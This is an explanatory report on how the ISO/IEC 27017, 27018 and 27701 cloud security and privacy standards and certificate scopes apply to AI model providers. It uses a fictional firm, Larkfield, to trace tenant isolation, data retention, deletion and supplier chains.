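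Suppose an insurer uses claims software from a vendor, which calls Larkfield's model, which runs on the GPU company's servers. Each contract gives the supplier 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it. If an intruder gets into the GPU servers, the GPU company tells Larkfield, Larkfield tells the vendor, and the vendor tells the insurer. The insurer may hear nine days after the GPU company found out, even though every firm met its deadline. The insurer could have asked for a limit on the total delay, but it would first need to know that the GPU company was involved. Control 5.21, on the supply chain, is the best place in the standard to raise this, since the general guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 includes having suppliers pass security requirements on to their subcontractors.

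### Segregation in virtual environments (8.35)

Cloud companies keep prices down by sharing equipment among customers. According to ITU, this creates a risk that one customer could reach another's virtual machines, network traffic or leftover data. Those who share a system are called tenants. ITU describes a tenant as a group of users with access to the same set of resources, so one customer can have several. Larkfield, for example, might use separate tenants for its research and its live service.

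The 2015 control states that a customer's virtual environment "should be protected from other cloud service customers and unauthorized persons". In the accompanying guidance, ITU says the provider should separate tenants' data, applications, operating systems, storage and networks, and keep its own administration separate from all of them. The provider should also consider the risks of running customer-supplied software. ISO27001security summarises the 2026 control similarly, as isolating tenants from each other and protecting the provider's platform from them.

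On rented GPUs, the isolation usually comes from virtual machines, containers or both. Each virtual machine has its own operating system. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and all the containers on a machine share one operating system. A flaw in that system or in the software that manages the containers can therefore expose all of them. The provider also has to clear the GPU's memory and the disks before giving a server to another customer.

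The control is less suited to a managed endpoint, because the customer has no virtual environment of its own. One copy of a model commonly processes requests from many customers together on the same GPU. Only the serving software keeps one insurer's letter separate from another company's source code. Virtual machines would not help unless the provider ran a separate copy of the model for each customer, which would be expensive.

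Fine-tuning platforms are somewhere in between. Training may run in its own container, but the provider often keeps many customers' tuned weights in shared storage and loads them as needed. The 2015 text gives a similar example, in which a table records who owns what in shared storage and access controls on the table keep customers' data separate. If the platform looked up the wrong row, an insurer could receive answers from a model trained on a competitor's letters.

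### When isolation failed on AI platforms

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. The toolkit has extensive privileges, and it trusted settings from inside a container. A customer with a malicious container could therefore take over the whole machine, including any other customers' data and models on it. NVIDIA released a fix and rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Wiz had reported in 2024 another serious container escape flaw in the same toolkit.

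A provider probably would not have had to do more to meet 8.35. The 2015 guidance calls for "appropriate" isolation without defining it. The day before Wiz published, a provider that relied on containers alone, kept the toolkit up to date and had considered the risk of customers' software could reasonably have claimed to follow that guidance. Wiz advised against using containers as the only barrier and recommended at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. The 2026 edition still leaves the choice of controls to each organisation's risk assessment, so a provider can decide that containers are enough.

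Control 8.8, on technical vulnerabilities, applied once the fix existed. On a shared machine, only the provider could install it. If Larkfield had rented a whole server, it would probably have had to install the fix itself. However, GPU companies often supply servers with the toolkit already installed, and a customer could easily assume that they also update it. Updating the toolkit is therefore a good example of a task to write into the agreement under 5.38.

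Renting a whole server would also have kept other customers off the machine. In ISO/IEC 27001 terms, that avoids the risk of an attack by one of them instead of reducing it. Hinson complains that ISO/IEC 27017 has little on risk treatments other than adding controls. The omission matters here because an unshared machine, though it costs more, may be the most reliable protection a small AI firm can buy.

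Wiz published two cases in 2024 that are less favourable to the providers, Hugging Face and Replicate. Both companies let customers upload models and run them on the platform. Model files can contain code, and Wiz's researchers uploaded models that ran their code inside each company's systems. At Hugging Face, they gained access that could have exposed other customers' models. At Replicate, they reached a shared queue of different customers' requests and results, which an attacker could have read or altered. Both companies fixed the problems.

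The 2015 guidance was specific enough to help here. An uploaded model that contains code is customer-supplied software, and the provider should have considered its risks. Separate guidance on networks, which ITU also reprints, advises providers to separate tenants' network access, and the shared queue at Replicate was a weak point in that separation. An auditor who knew that a model file can run code would have had grounds to ask about both issues, but one who thought of models as data might have missed them.

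A third kind of leak comes from shared caches and requires no breakout. To save computation, some providers keep the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again, which makes the second answer faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) found seven providers that shared this cache among their customers. A customer could therefore tell from a fast answer that someone else had recently sent the same text. The leak is small, and a provider can stop it by keeping a separate cache for each customer. Whether it breaches the segregation control is debatable, because the control is worded for virtual environments and these customers had none.

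The network guidance advises customers to define the isolation they need and to verify that the provider meets it, with the provider's help where appropriate. The 2015 segregation control had no advice for customers, but Cloudaware's guide to 8.35 starts with the customer setting an isolation requirement. Larkfield could require that no other customer's containers share an operating system with its own. A provider can answer yes or no to that requirement, whereas almost any provider could claim to offer "appropriate isolation".

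### Unauthorised use of cloud services (8.36)

The last added control is mainly for customers, according to ISO27001security. Cloudaware's main example is a department that opens a cloud account without telling the people responsible for security. A policy can forbid this, but the company also needs a way to find such accounts, identify their owners, and approve or close them.

At an AI firm, the accounts could hold valuable data such as model weights. A Larkfield engineer who is tired of waiting for a GPU might rent one from another company with a credit card and copy the fine-tuned weights there for the weekend. Larkfield's controls on its main storage would not protect that copy. A claims handler at an insurer could do similar harm by pasting a letter into a personal chatbot account. The insurer's agreement with Larkfield would not cover that copy of the letter, and Larkfield would have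 no record of it.

Card statements and network records can reveal some of these accounts. Detection is harder when an employee uses a personal account with a provider the company has approved, because the traffic goes to the same address as permitted traffic. A filter then has to distinguish between accounts as well as websites, which some providers support for business customers. Larkfield could also make the shortcut less tempting by giving its engineers an approved way to get a spare GPU on a Friday afternoon.

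## What does ISO/IEC 27018 ask of a provider that receives personal data in prompts?

ISO/IEC 27017 gives much the same advice whether a leaked file contains source code or a patient's diagnosis. ISO/IEC 27018 adds guidance for information about people, which ISO calls personally identifiable information (PII). The PII principal is the person the information describes. The PII controller decides why and how to process the information, and a PII processor handles it on the controller's instructions.

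The standard is written for public cloud providers acting as PII processors. According to ISO (2025), a provider is a processor rather than a controller only if it has no objectives for the data beyond those its customer sets and the operations needed to achieve them. AI companies can find this condition hard to meet, because prompts are useful to them as training data and as evidence of misuse.

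Suppose Larkfield stops running its own model and sends claim letters to another company's managed endpoint. A health insurer gives Larkfield a letter about Anna Reid's knee operation. The insurer is the controller, Larkfield is a processor, and the endpoint company is a processor working as Larkfield's subcontractor. The endpoint company probably won't know that it holds a medical record. According to a note in the previous edition, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 27018:2020* (2020), a processor typically cannot tell what kind of information it has unless the customer makes this clear. A company that receives millions of prompts a day therefore has to handle every prompt as though it might contain a patient's name.

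### Eleven principles and a light revision

Like ISO/IEC 27017, ISO/IEC 27018 follows ISO/IEC 27002 control by control, and most of its main clauses add nothing to that text, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27018*. Most of the new material is in Annex A, which groups extra controls under the 11 privacy principles of ISO/IEC 29100, a general framework for handling personal data. The principles include consent, data minimisation, openness and accountability.

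The contents list of the previous edition, ISO (2019), shows 25 controls in the annex. Thirteen come under information security, and three principles (collection limitation, accuracy, and individual participation) have none, probably because the controller makes most of the decisions in those areas. For instance, the insurer decides whether Larkfield needs to see Reid's name.

The first edition of ISO/IEC 27018 appeared in 2014, and the second, in 2019, mainly corrected an editorial mistake. The third, published in August 2025, aligned the text with ISO/IEC 27002:2022 and added Annex B. The annex's title refers to correspondence with the 2019 edition, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27018:2025* explains that the annex provides backwards compatibility, although ISO's sales page describes it as extended implementation guidance.

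Some of the wording also became softer. Annex A was "normative" in 2019 and is now "informative". A provider that left out a control used to need a documented justification, and now it "should" provide one. The 2019 edition listed four objectives, the first of which was to help providers comply with their legal obligations. The new edition lists three, and legal compliance appears only in a note, as something ISO expects of providers. These changes may make little difference in practice, since the whole document was already guidance.

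### The main extra controls

The control numbers below come from the 2019 edition.

A provider should process PII only as its customer instructs (A.3.1). It needs the customer's express consent to use PII for marketing or advertising (A.3.2), and it cannot make that consent a condition of the service, according to *ISO's New Cloud Privacy Standard*, a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling in The National Law Review. It should also help customers respond when people exercise their rights (A.2.1), for example when Reid asks the insurer for a copy of everything it holds about her.

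Before a customer signs a contract, the provider should disclose its subcontractors (A.8.1) and the countries where they may process the data (A.12.1). The endpoint company would tell Larkfield which cloud hosts it uses, and Larkfield would tell the insurer that it uses the endpoint company. The insurer would learn about the cloud hosts only if Larkfield passed that information on.

If police or a litigant asks for data, the provider should refuse any request that isn't legally binding. Information Integrity Solutions' *ISO/IEC 27018 Primer* adds that the provider should consult the customer before disclosing anything, where possible, and notify the customer of law enforcement requests where the law allows (A.6.1). The provider should also record what it discloses (A.6.2).

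The provider should promptly notify the customer after a breach (A.10.1). "Promptly" can mean different things in different contracts, so delays can still add up along a chain of suppliers.

The provider also needs a policy for returning, transferring and disposing of PII (A.10.3). The control doesn't set a retention period, so a company that deletes prompts after a week and one that deletes them after two years could both comply, provided each follows its own policy.

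### One patient's name in a hosted model

The table follows Reid's letter from the contract to deletion.

| Step | What happens to the letter | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Larkfield learns which companies will handle it, and where | A.8.1, A.12.1 |
| API request | It crosses the internet in encrypted form | A.11.6 |
| Inference | The model produces a recommendation, and the serving software may leave temporary copies | A.3.1, A.5.1 |
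| Logging | The endpoint company stores the letter and the answer | 12.4.1, 12.4.2 (8.15 in 2025) |
| Abuse monitoring | Software, and occasionally an employee, checks the text for misuse | A.3.1, A.11.1 |
| Retention | The letter stays on disk for a set period | A.10.3 |
| Deletion | The company erases it and later reuses the disk space | A.10.3, A.11.13 |

The last four rows depend largely on the provider's terms. In *Security & privacy*, OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default and to encrypt content in transit and in storage. It also offers a data processing addendum, the contract that sets out its duties as a processor. For patient data, it offers a business associate agreement, which US health privacy law requires before a company handles records for a hospital or health insurer.

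OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement can use endpoints that never log the text. The 30-day limit doesn't cover API features that store content for an application to reuse, and customers control how long that content stays. If Larkfield used such a feature and forgot about it, Reid's letter could remain stored for years after the log was deleted.

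Anthropic's published terms for business customers in 2025 were similar. Anthropic did not train on their content by default, and it deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days. But if its systems flagged a prompt as violating its usage policy, it could keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Reid's letter is unlikely to be flagged, but automated systems make mistakes, and a letter describing an overdose or an assault might be flagged more easily than one about a knee.

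Both sets of terms seem compatible with ISO/IEC 27018. The 2019 guidance on logs notes that they can contain PII and recommends deleting them within a specified, documented period. The 30-day period and the two-year period for flagged text both meet that description. Larkfield has to take the two-year exception into account in its own promises. If it tells the insurer that nobody will keep a letter longer than 30 days, it is promising more than its supplier has.

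Deleting the endpoint company's copy also does not remove copies held elsewhere. Larkfield keeps the text of failed requests for seven days, and the insurer will keep the original letter as long as it needs the claim file.

### When a processor becomes a controller

A provider that trains its general models on customers' prompts has an objective of its own, so it no longer meets ISO's condition for being a processor. Similarly, under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The provider then needs its own legal basis for using Reid's data and owes duties to her directly. Most of ISO/IEC 27018 would still be sensible advice for the provider, but ISO warns that controllers usually have additional obligations that the document doesn't specify.

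A provider can remain a processor when it fine-tunes a model on a customer's instructions, for example if Larkfield uploads letters to have a model tuned for Larkfield alone. The provider would take on a second role if it also used the letters to improve the model it sells to everyone.

A contract term in which the customer "instructs" the provider to use prompts for improving its models looks like a weak way around the problem. Larkfield wants recommendations on claims, and improving the model for the provider's other customers is mainly the provider's objective, regardless of the contract's wording. However, the ban on making consent a condition of service would not clearly prevent such a term, because A.3.2 covers marketing and advertising, and the standard's drafters were not thinking of model training in 2014.

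Abuse monitoring is a harder case. Checking prompts for misuse is arguably part of running a secure service, and so one of the operations needed to achieve the customer's objectives. That seems reasonable when somebody is using a stolen key to send spam. The argument is weaker when the provider scans an insurer's letters for signs of weapons research, which serves the public and the provider's own policies but does little for the insurer. The longer a provider keeps flagged text for such purposes, the more it looks like a controller. The standard doesn't settle which role applies, so a careful contract would state which one the provider claims for this work.

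ISO notes that a provider may be a controller for its customers' account information, such as billing contacts, and excludes this from the standard.

The roles also change with the product. OpenAI lets individual ChatGPT users decide whether it may train on their chats. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans to make a similar choice, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed. If a claims handler pastes Reid's letter into a personal account, the provider may train on it with the handler's permission, even though neither Reid nor the insurer has agreed.

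### Deleting what a model has learned

Engineers can find a letter in a log by its account and date, and erase it. If a model has trained on the letter, whatever it retains is spread across billions of weights that also encode everything else it learned, so no engineer can pick out the ones that hold Reid's name. The model may not have retained the name at all, since models memorise only some of their training data word for word, but this is hard to establish for any one letter.

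Removing the letter from the training data and retraining the model is the most dependable remedy, but this can have side effects. Borkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* that removing some personal details could cause a model to memorise others. Adding some people's details increased the memorisation of other people's by as much as 7.5 times. Details that a model did not at first appear to have memorised could also become extractable after it trained on similar-looking ones.

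The figure of 7.5 is the highest in their experiments and may not apply to a much larger commercial model. Still, the finding complicates deletion requests. If Larkfield honours Reid's request by retraining without her letter, the new model might reveal a different patient's address. Larkfield would have to test the whole model again, not just check that Reid's name had gone.

Larkfield moves to a newer base model every few months, so it could leave Reid's letter out of the next round of fine-tuning, delete the old weights and tell the insurer when it had done so. A company that spent many millions of dollars training a general model is unlikely to retrain it for one person. It might instead filter the model's answers or try to adjust the weights so that the name no longer appears. A filter leaves the memorised text in the weights, and anyone who copied them could run the model without the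 filter.

A disposal policy under A.10.3 works well for files, backups and logs, but ISO/IEC 27018 has no separate control for trained models. Larkfield should therefore state in its contracts whether "deletion" includes the model's weights.

### A court order and a deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Ona T. Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison expressed alarm that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs with a 30-day retention policy.

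According to OpenAI, the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. A small clinic on the Team plan would therefore have had its deleted chats preserved, unlike a hospital on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI appealed, calling the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. OpenAI stored the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

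The obligation to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI and the news plaintiffs had agreed on what the company still had to save, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation* (2025). Wang signed the order confirming this, with some exceptions, on 9 October (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

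After the order ended, OpenAI said in an update on 22 October that it would continue to store limited user data dating from April to September 2025, although it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The data presumably goes back to April because those logs had not yet reached their 30-day limit when the order arrived in May.

Logs can also leave the company. In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in the same litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles, so they are a different set from the logs it had to preserve in 2025.

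OpenAI did not obviously depart from ISO/IEC 27018 by obeying the court's May order to keep data. Its deletion terms already had an exception for legal duties, and the order did not require it to hand the data over, so the control on disclosure requests (A.6.1) arguably did not apply. But a customer who had read only the words "30 days" in those terms would have been surprised that OpenAI kept the data longer.

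If Larkfield had sent Reid's letter to OpenAI's ordinary API in June 2025, the model's answer, which might well repeat her name and diagnosis, would have stayed in storage past July. Larkfield would then have broken any unconditional 30-day promise it had made to the insurer, through no fault of its own. It could write the same legal exception into its own contracts and promise to tell insurers when a supplier receives such an order. Zero Data Retention would have protected the letter better, because OpenAI kept no prompts or answers from customers who had it, and so had none to preserve. However, Larkfield would need to keep its own records to investigate a bad recommendation later.

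### ISO/IEC 27701 and the management of privacy

ISO/IEC 27701 sets requirements for a privacy information management system (PIMS), which works like an ISMS but governs the handling of personal data. The standard covers controllers as well as processors, so the insurer, Larkfield and the endpoint company could each be certified against it.

The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation needed an ISMS before it could add a PIMS. ISO (2025) redrafted it as a stand-alone standard. The certification body DNV gives 14 October 2025 as the release date and confirms that organisations can now certify a PIMS by itself (*Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*). This could suit a company that handles a lot of personal data but doesn't want to certify its whole security programme. But a buyer can no longer assume that a provider with an ISO/IEC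 27701 certificate also has one for ISO/IEC 27001.

The new edition has 78 controls, 31 for controllers, 18 for processors and 29 for both, according to ISMS.online's *How is Annex A structured in ISO 27701:2025?*. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, describes the controls as requirements because the annex is normative. That may be too strong, since ISO/IEC 27001's annex is also normative and its controls are not mandatory.

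The processor controls overlap heavily with ISO/IEC 27018, and an annex maps one standard to the other. For example, a processor may use PII only for the purposes in the customer's documented instructions, and must reject disclosure requests that are not legally binding. The controller controls also cover matters such as the legal basis for processing, consent and automated decisions. The insurer would need to consider the controls on automated decisions if it let Larkfield's model refuse Reid's claim without human review.

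Risk assessment is arguably the more important difference. The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 required an organisation to consider the consequences of a risk for PII principals as well as for itself. Larkfield would have had to score the harm to people like Reid, so the risk of a leak could have needed treatment even if the leak would do the firm little harm.

According to ISMS.online, certificates for the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 remain valid until they expire or until October 2028, whichever comes first. OpenAI still lists its certificate under that edition, so a buyer who sees "ISO 27701" on a security page needs to check the year to know whether the certificate depends on an ISMS.

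## What does a certificate's scope cover at an AI company?

A certificate's scope determines which parts of the company the auditor examined. The year on the certificate shows only which edition of the standard the auditor applied. A company can certify one product and leave out the rest of its business, so a certificate for an AI company's paid chatbot might not cover the free version, the cluster where the company trains its models, or the storage where it keeps the weights.

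### How a company draws the boundary

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to "determine the boundaries and applicability" of its ISMS. The organisation must consider its circumstances, what interested parties require, and the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of other organisations. In *ISO 27001 Certification*, Tamura (2025) counts contracts, infrastructure and legal duties among the circumstances, and customers, shareholders, employees and governments among the interested parties. High Table's *ISO27001:2022 Clause 4.3 Determining The Scope Of The Information Security Management System* reproduces the clause's final sentence, which requires the organisation to document the scope.

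Tamura, an auditor at the certification body Schellman, suggests starting with the information that customers expect the company to protect. The company then adds the systems that store, process or transmit it, and the people, departments and locations that work with those systems. At Larkfield, this puts nearly everything in scope, because claim letters pass through the inference servers, the logs and the fine-tuning data, and the same few engineers look after all three. Tamura says small firms very commonly certify the whole organisation because their employees have too many roles to separate.

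The same method can give a different answer at a company that trains general models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, so a business customer's prompts should not normally reach the training cluster. If either company started from customers' information, it could reasonably include the API servers and logs in its scope but leave out the cluster. Other interested parties might want the cluster included, such as shareholders, who would lose money if somebody stole the weights, or a government worried about who had them. But the company decides which of these parties' requirements its ISMS will address.

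A cluster outside the boundary can still matter to the ISMS because finished weights have to move from it to the API servers. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines an organisation broadly enough to include one part of a company. The training division is then arguably "another organisation", and the certified part has to consider its dependence on that division much as it would with a supplier. It might, for example, check that the weights arrive unaltered, but it would not have to control who can copy them before they leave the cluster.

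The auditor does not choose the boundary but can object to one that makes no sense. If Larkfield included its inference servers but left out the engineers who administer them, an auditor would very likely ask how it could manage the servers' security without those engineers. The certificate must also identify the activities, products and services at each site "without being misleading or ambiguous", a rule quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 37.15 Certification documents (8.2 of ISO 17021-1)* (2019). The wording matters because auditors do not examine or test anything outside the scope, as the certification body Brand Compliance warns its clients in *Tips to describe a proper scope*.

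### What AI companies publish

OpenAI publishes more detail than most model developers. According to its *Trust Portal*, its certificate covers an ISMS that conforms to ISO/IEC 27001:2022 for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. According to the same notice, OpenAI's controls also conform to the control sets of ISO/IEC 27017:2015 and ISO/IEC 27018:2019, the previous editions of both cloud standards.

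OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has a table that checks eight enterprise products against SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27701:2019 and ISO/IEC 27001:2022. Six products have ticks for all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents, have two ticks each, so their customers should check which column is blank before they rely on ISO/IEC 27001. A blank can mean either "not in scope" or "not applicable". The table has no columns for ISO/IEC 27017 or 27018.

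The two pages also differ on ChatGPT for Healthcare and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Both are among the six fully ticked products, but neither appears in the notice on the portal. OpenAI may have extended the certificate to cover them since it wrote the notice, or it may regard the healthcare product as a version of ChatGPT Enterprise. A hospital that needs to know can ask for the current certificate.

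Neither page lists a consumer product under ISO/IEC 27001. By contrast, OpenAI describes its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, as covering "consumer and business AI products and models". The difference suggests that the security certificate has a narrower scope but does not prove it, because the free version of ChatGPT could well share servers and staff with the listed products.

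Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001:2022 on a page about its commercial products, "such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API", and sends users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to another page. It treats Claude Code, its coding tool, as a consumer product when someone uses it through one of those plans. A company whose developers pay for their own Pro accounts therefore can't rely on the commercial page. Anthropic gives no scope statement on the commercial page and does not mention ISO/IEC 27017 or 27018 there, but customers can request the documents.

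Google Cloud's list of 16 July 2026 includes the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, under all three standards, in the section for Workspace, Google's office software. EY CertifyPoint (2024), Google's certification body, limited a certificate for the company's shared infrastructure to "Enterprise Customers". It used the same words on a 2024 certificate for Google's cloud products and a 2025 certificate for its advertising products. If the Workspace certificate has the same limit, it covers an employee's use of Gemini through a company account but not through a private one.

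Large cloud providers publish long lists of the services their certificates cover, and the exclusions are easy to miss. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, dated 1 June 2026, includes Amazon Bedrock, a managed service through which customers call models from several developers. A short note in brackets excludes Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue of further models. A developer choosing a model might not realise that the choice also determines whether the service is in scope.

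Amazon SageMaker AI, which customers use to train and host their own models, is also in scope, but AWS excludes its "Public Workforce and Vendor Workforce", the outside workers who can label a customer's data. If Larkfield hired labellers this way, AWS's certificate would cover the platform but not the people listed in Larkfield's risk register as the likely source of poisoned letters. Some AWS services, such as its consultancy, are in scope only for ISO/IEC 27001.

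Specialist AI clouds can be harder to assess from their public pages. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI companies, displays badges without edition years for all three standards in its *Trust Center*. It offers a status for each product, but customers have to request access to the detailed documents. DCAI, which runs AI infrastructure in Denmark, reports that its ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers its infrastructure, its data centre environment and the internal processes that protect customers' workloads. That sounds broad, but DCAI doesn't quote the scope in its announcement and describes the certification body only as "an independent firm".

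The French model developer Mistral publishes even less. In *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*, it answers yes and says it "complies with" ISO 27001 and 27701, but names no products, sites or editions. In *Compliance programs*, CoreWeave says it "aligns" its programmes with the standards, which is an even weaker claim because a company can do that without hiring an auditor. Both companies offer further evidence on request, so they may have chosen their words loosely, but a buyer should ask for the certificate itself.

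| Provider | Coverage named on public pages | Consumer products | Provider's own training clusters, research environments and weight storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and others | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic | Commercial products, including Claude for Work and the API | On a separate page | Not named |
| Google Cloud | Long list, including generative AI on Vertex AI | Gemini app, under Workspace | Not named |
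| AWS | Long list, including Bedrock and SageMaker AI | Not named | Not named |
| CoreWeave | Status by product, on request | Not named | Not named |
| DCAI | Infrastructure, data centre and internal processes | Not named | Data centre environment, in general terms |
| Mistral | None | Not named | Not named |

The last column differs between cloud companies and model developers. AWS lists the servers and storage it rents out, which covers its side of the machines where customers train models and keep weights. The list doesn't show whether Amazon's own researchers work inside the same ISMS. Google's 2024 infrastructure certificate comes closest to an answer because it names data centres, but it covers "selected production infrastructure" there. It is unclear whether a cluster that trains unreleased models counts as production.

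None of this proves that training clusters or weights are outside a certificate. The servers behind OpenAI's API load model weights from storage, and an auditor would expect the company to include that storage in the scope or treat it as a dependency. Coverage is less clear for unreleased models and the unfinished versions that researchers keep, since no product on the list relies on them. A customer would have to ask the company whether the certificate covers those.

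### Why certificates do not pass upward

A hosted AI service usually depends on several companies, each of which may or may not have its own certificate. Suppose an insurer uses Larkfield's model, Larkfield rents GPUs from a cloud company, and the cloud company rents space in another company's data centre. The data centre's operator might hold a certificate like the one Schellman (2025) issued to Equinix, which covers data centres and services such as colocation (renting out space for other companies' equipment). The cloud company and Larkfield would each need a separate certificate for their own work.

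A cloud provider's certificate does not make its customers certified. The software vendor Unless, which runs its service on AWS, says in its *Company policies* that it is "not automatically certified by association". AWS's auditors do not check who at Unless can read a customer's files. Model developers such as OpenAI, which runs the infrastructure for its products on other companies' clouds, are in the same position.

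The certificates lower down are still useful. Larkfield can't inspect the locks on a data centre in another country, so it can use the operator's certificate as evidence when it assesses its suppliers. Cloud companies do something similar. According to its *Security* page, CoreWeave requires its colocation providers to adhere to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 throughout their contracts.

But even if every company in a chain holds a certificate, something important can be left uncovered. Suppose Larkfield certifies only its live service and treats fine-tuning as research. The fine-tuned weights sit on certified hardware in a certified building, but 15 engineers can download them from a research account that no certified ISMS governs. The cloud company has met its own responsibility by admitting only users with a valid password. An insurer that only checked whether each company had a certificate would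 miss the gap.

Companies also display their suppliers' certificates, which can confuse readers. Cherry Servers, a server rental company, hosts a copy of Equinix's certificate on its website. Osotspa, a Thai drinks company, hosts Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft, which covers Azure and other online services. That certificate expired on 17 June 2026. Microsoft may have a newer one, but visitors would have to look for it elsewhere.

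### How to read a certificate

A buyer can check a certificate in seven steps, shown here with the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that Bureau Veritas issued for IBM Cloud Infrastructure on 27 August 2026.

1. Check the legal entity against the contract. BSI's *Mistral Data Limited* is a directory entry for a London software firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and a hurried buyer could mistake it for the French model developer. The IBM certificate names "IBM Cloud Infrastructure (IaaS)", a business unit that rents out servers and storage, at an address in Dallas. Companies such as IBM Deutschland GmbH appear only in the list of sites. A customer whose contract is with another part of IBM may need a different certificate.

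2. Find the service by name. The IBM certificate lists 13 offerings, including virtual servers, bare metal servers (whole machines for one customer), firewalls and several kinds of storage. A firm that runs a downloaded model on IBM's virtual servers would therefore find its service. A firm that calls a model IBM hosts would not, because none of the 13 is an AI service.

3. Match the sites to the places where the provider will keep the data. Besides the headquarters, IBM's list has 46 entries in 12 countries. A customer who has chosen Frankfurt should look for the data centre's code, which has to be FRA02, FRA04 or FRA05. The listed role matters as well. The certificate covers design, development and support at the Dallas headquarters but only data centre operations at the other sites.

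4. Note the version of the Statement of Applicability and ask for that version. IBM's is v1.34, "dated 4/3/2026", which probably means 3 April, since the unit is American. OpenAI lists its own statement among the documents on its portal. If a provider won't share the statement, the buyer can ask whether it includes particular controls, such as 8.12 on data leakage.

5. Check the edition of each standard. IBM's certificate names ISO/IEC 27001:2022, which is current, but neither of the cloud standards. Those may have separate certificates. In BSI's *FTI Technology*, for instance, the directory gives the company one certificate number for ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and another for ISO/IEC 27017:2015.

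6. Look for the accreditation mark. LSTI's *Certificat de conformité N° 11250* (2025), for the French hosting company Ikoula, shows how this should look. It gives LSTI's accreditation number with COFRAC, the French accreditation body, and the website where a reader can check what the accreditation covers. IBM's certificate identifies the UK branch of Bureau Veritas as the "accredited entity". A buyer should confirm with the accreditation body that this branch may certify against ISO/IEC 27001.

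7. Check the expiry date and whether the certificate is still valid. IBM's runs until 1 October 2029, on condition that the management system continues to operate satisfactorily. The certification body could withdraw it before then, so the buyer should also scan the code on the certificate or look it up in the certifier's directory.

For a company that wants to run its own model on IBM's servers in Frankfurt, this certificate is good evidence about the layer beneath the model. The certificate doesn't mention GPUs, so the company should confirm that the GPU servers it rents are among the listed offerings.

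A provider can also claim more on its sales page than its certificate covers. OpenAI writes that its "products" are certified, but the certificate it describes is for a management system. Schellman states on a certificate it issued to the network company Lumen that the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes, or services". OpenAI's wording is common in the industry and probably not meant to mislead.

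### The case for a narrow scope

A company usually seeks certification because customers ask for it, and they ask about a particular product. Tamura considers it "entirely reasonable" to start with that product and redraw the boundary later. The company can add services through an audit, as AWS did with the two reported in *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with two additional services* (2025). Starting with one product means the company avoids paying auditors to visit unrelated offices, and its employees can learn to run a small ISMS before a large one.

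A narrow scope may also get a better audit. ISO/IEC require the audit team as a whole to be competent in everything the scope covers. Many auditors can assess an API, its logs and the staff who support it. Fewer have worked with a cluster of several thousand GPUs and could tell whether researchers had too much access to half-trained models. If the scope included the cluster, the auditors might check it only superficially, and the company could then advertise that check. An insurer that mainly wants to know what happens to its claim letters would probably benefit more from a thorough audit of the API.

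The main argument against a narrow scope is that a company can leave out the parts that are hardest to secure. Researchers need to copy models, change code and try things quickly, so the rules that suit a finished product would slow them down. A company can avoid that conflict by certifying only the product, but a thief can still steal the weights from whichever copy has the weakest protection. The product itself may also be poorly protected if one engineer's account gives access to both the research storage and the live service.

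According to ISMS.online's *How to set the scope of the ISMS*, powerful customers generally expect the certificate to cover the whole organisation. Size alone does not prevent this, since IBM holds a broad corporate certificate. A company could also certify its research division separately, using auditors who understand the work. Google already holds separate certificates for its infrastructure, cloud products and advertising.

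A narrow scope therefore seems fair for a young company answering its first customers. It is harder to defend at a large AI developer that has held a certificate for years and whose weights are among its most valuable assets, unless the company discloses what it has left out. ISMS.online advises companies to record what is out of scope, and AWS publishes several of its exclusions. A model developer could state in one sentence on its compliance page whether the certificate covers model training and the storage of unreleased weights.

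## How is a certificate audited and extended to the cloud standards?

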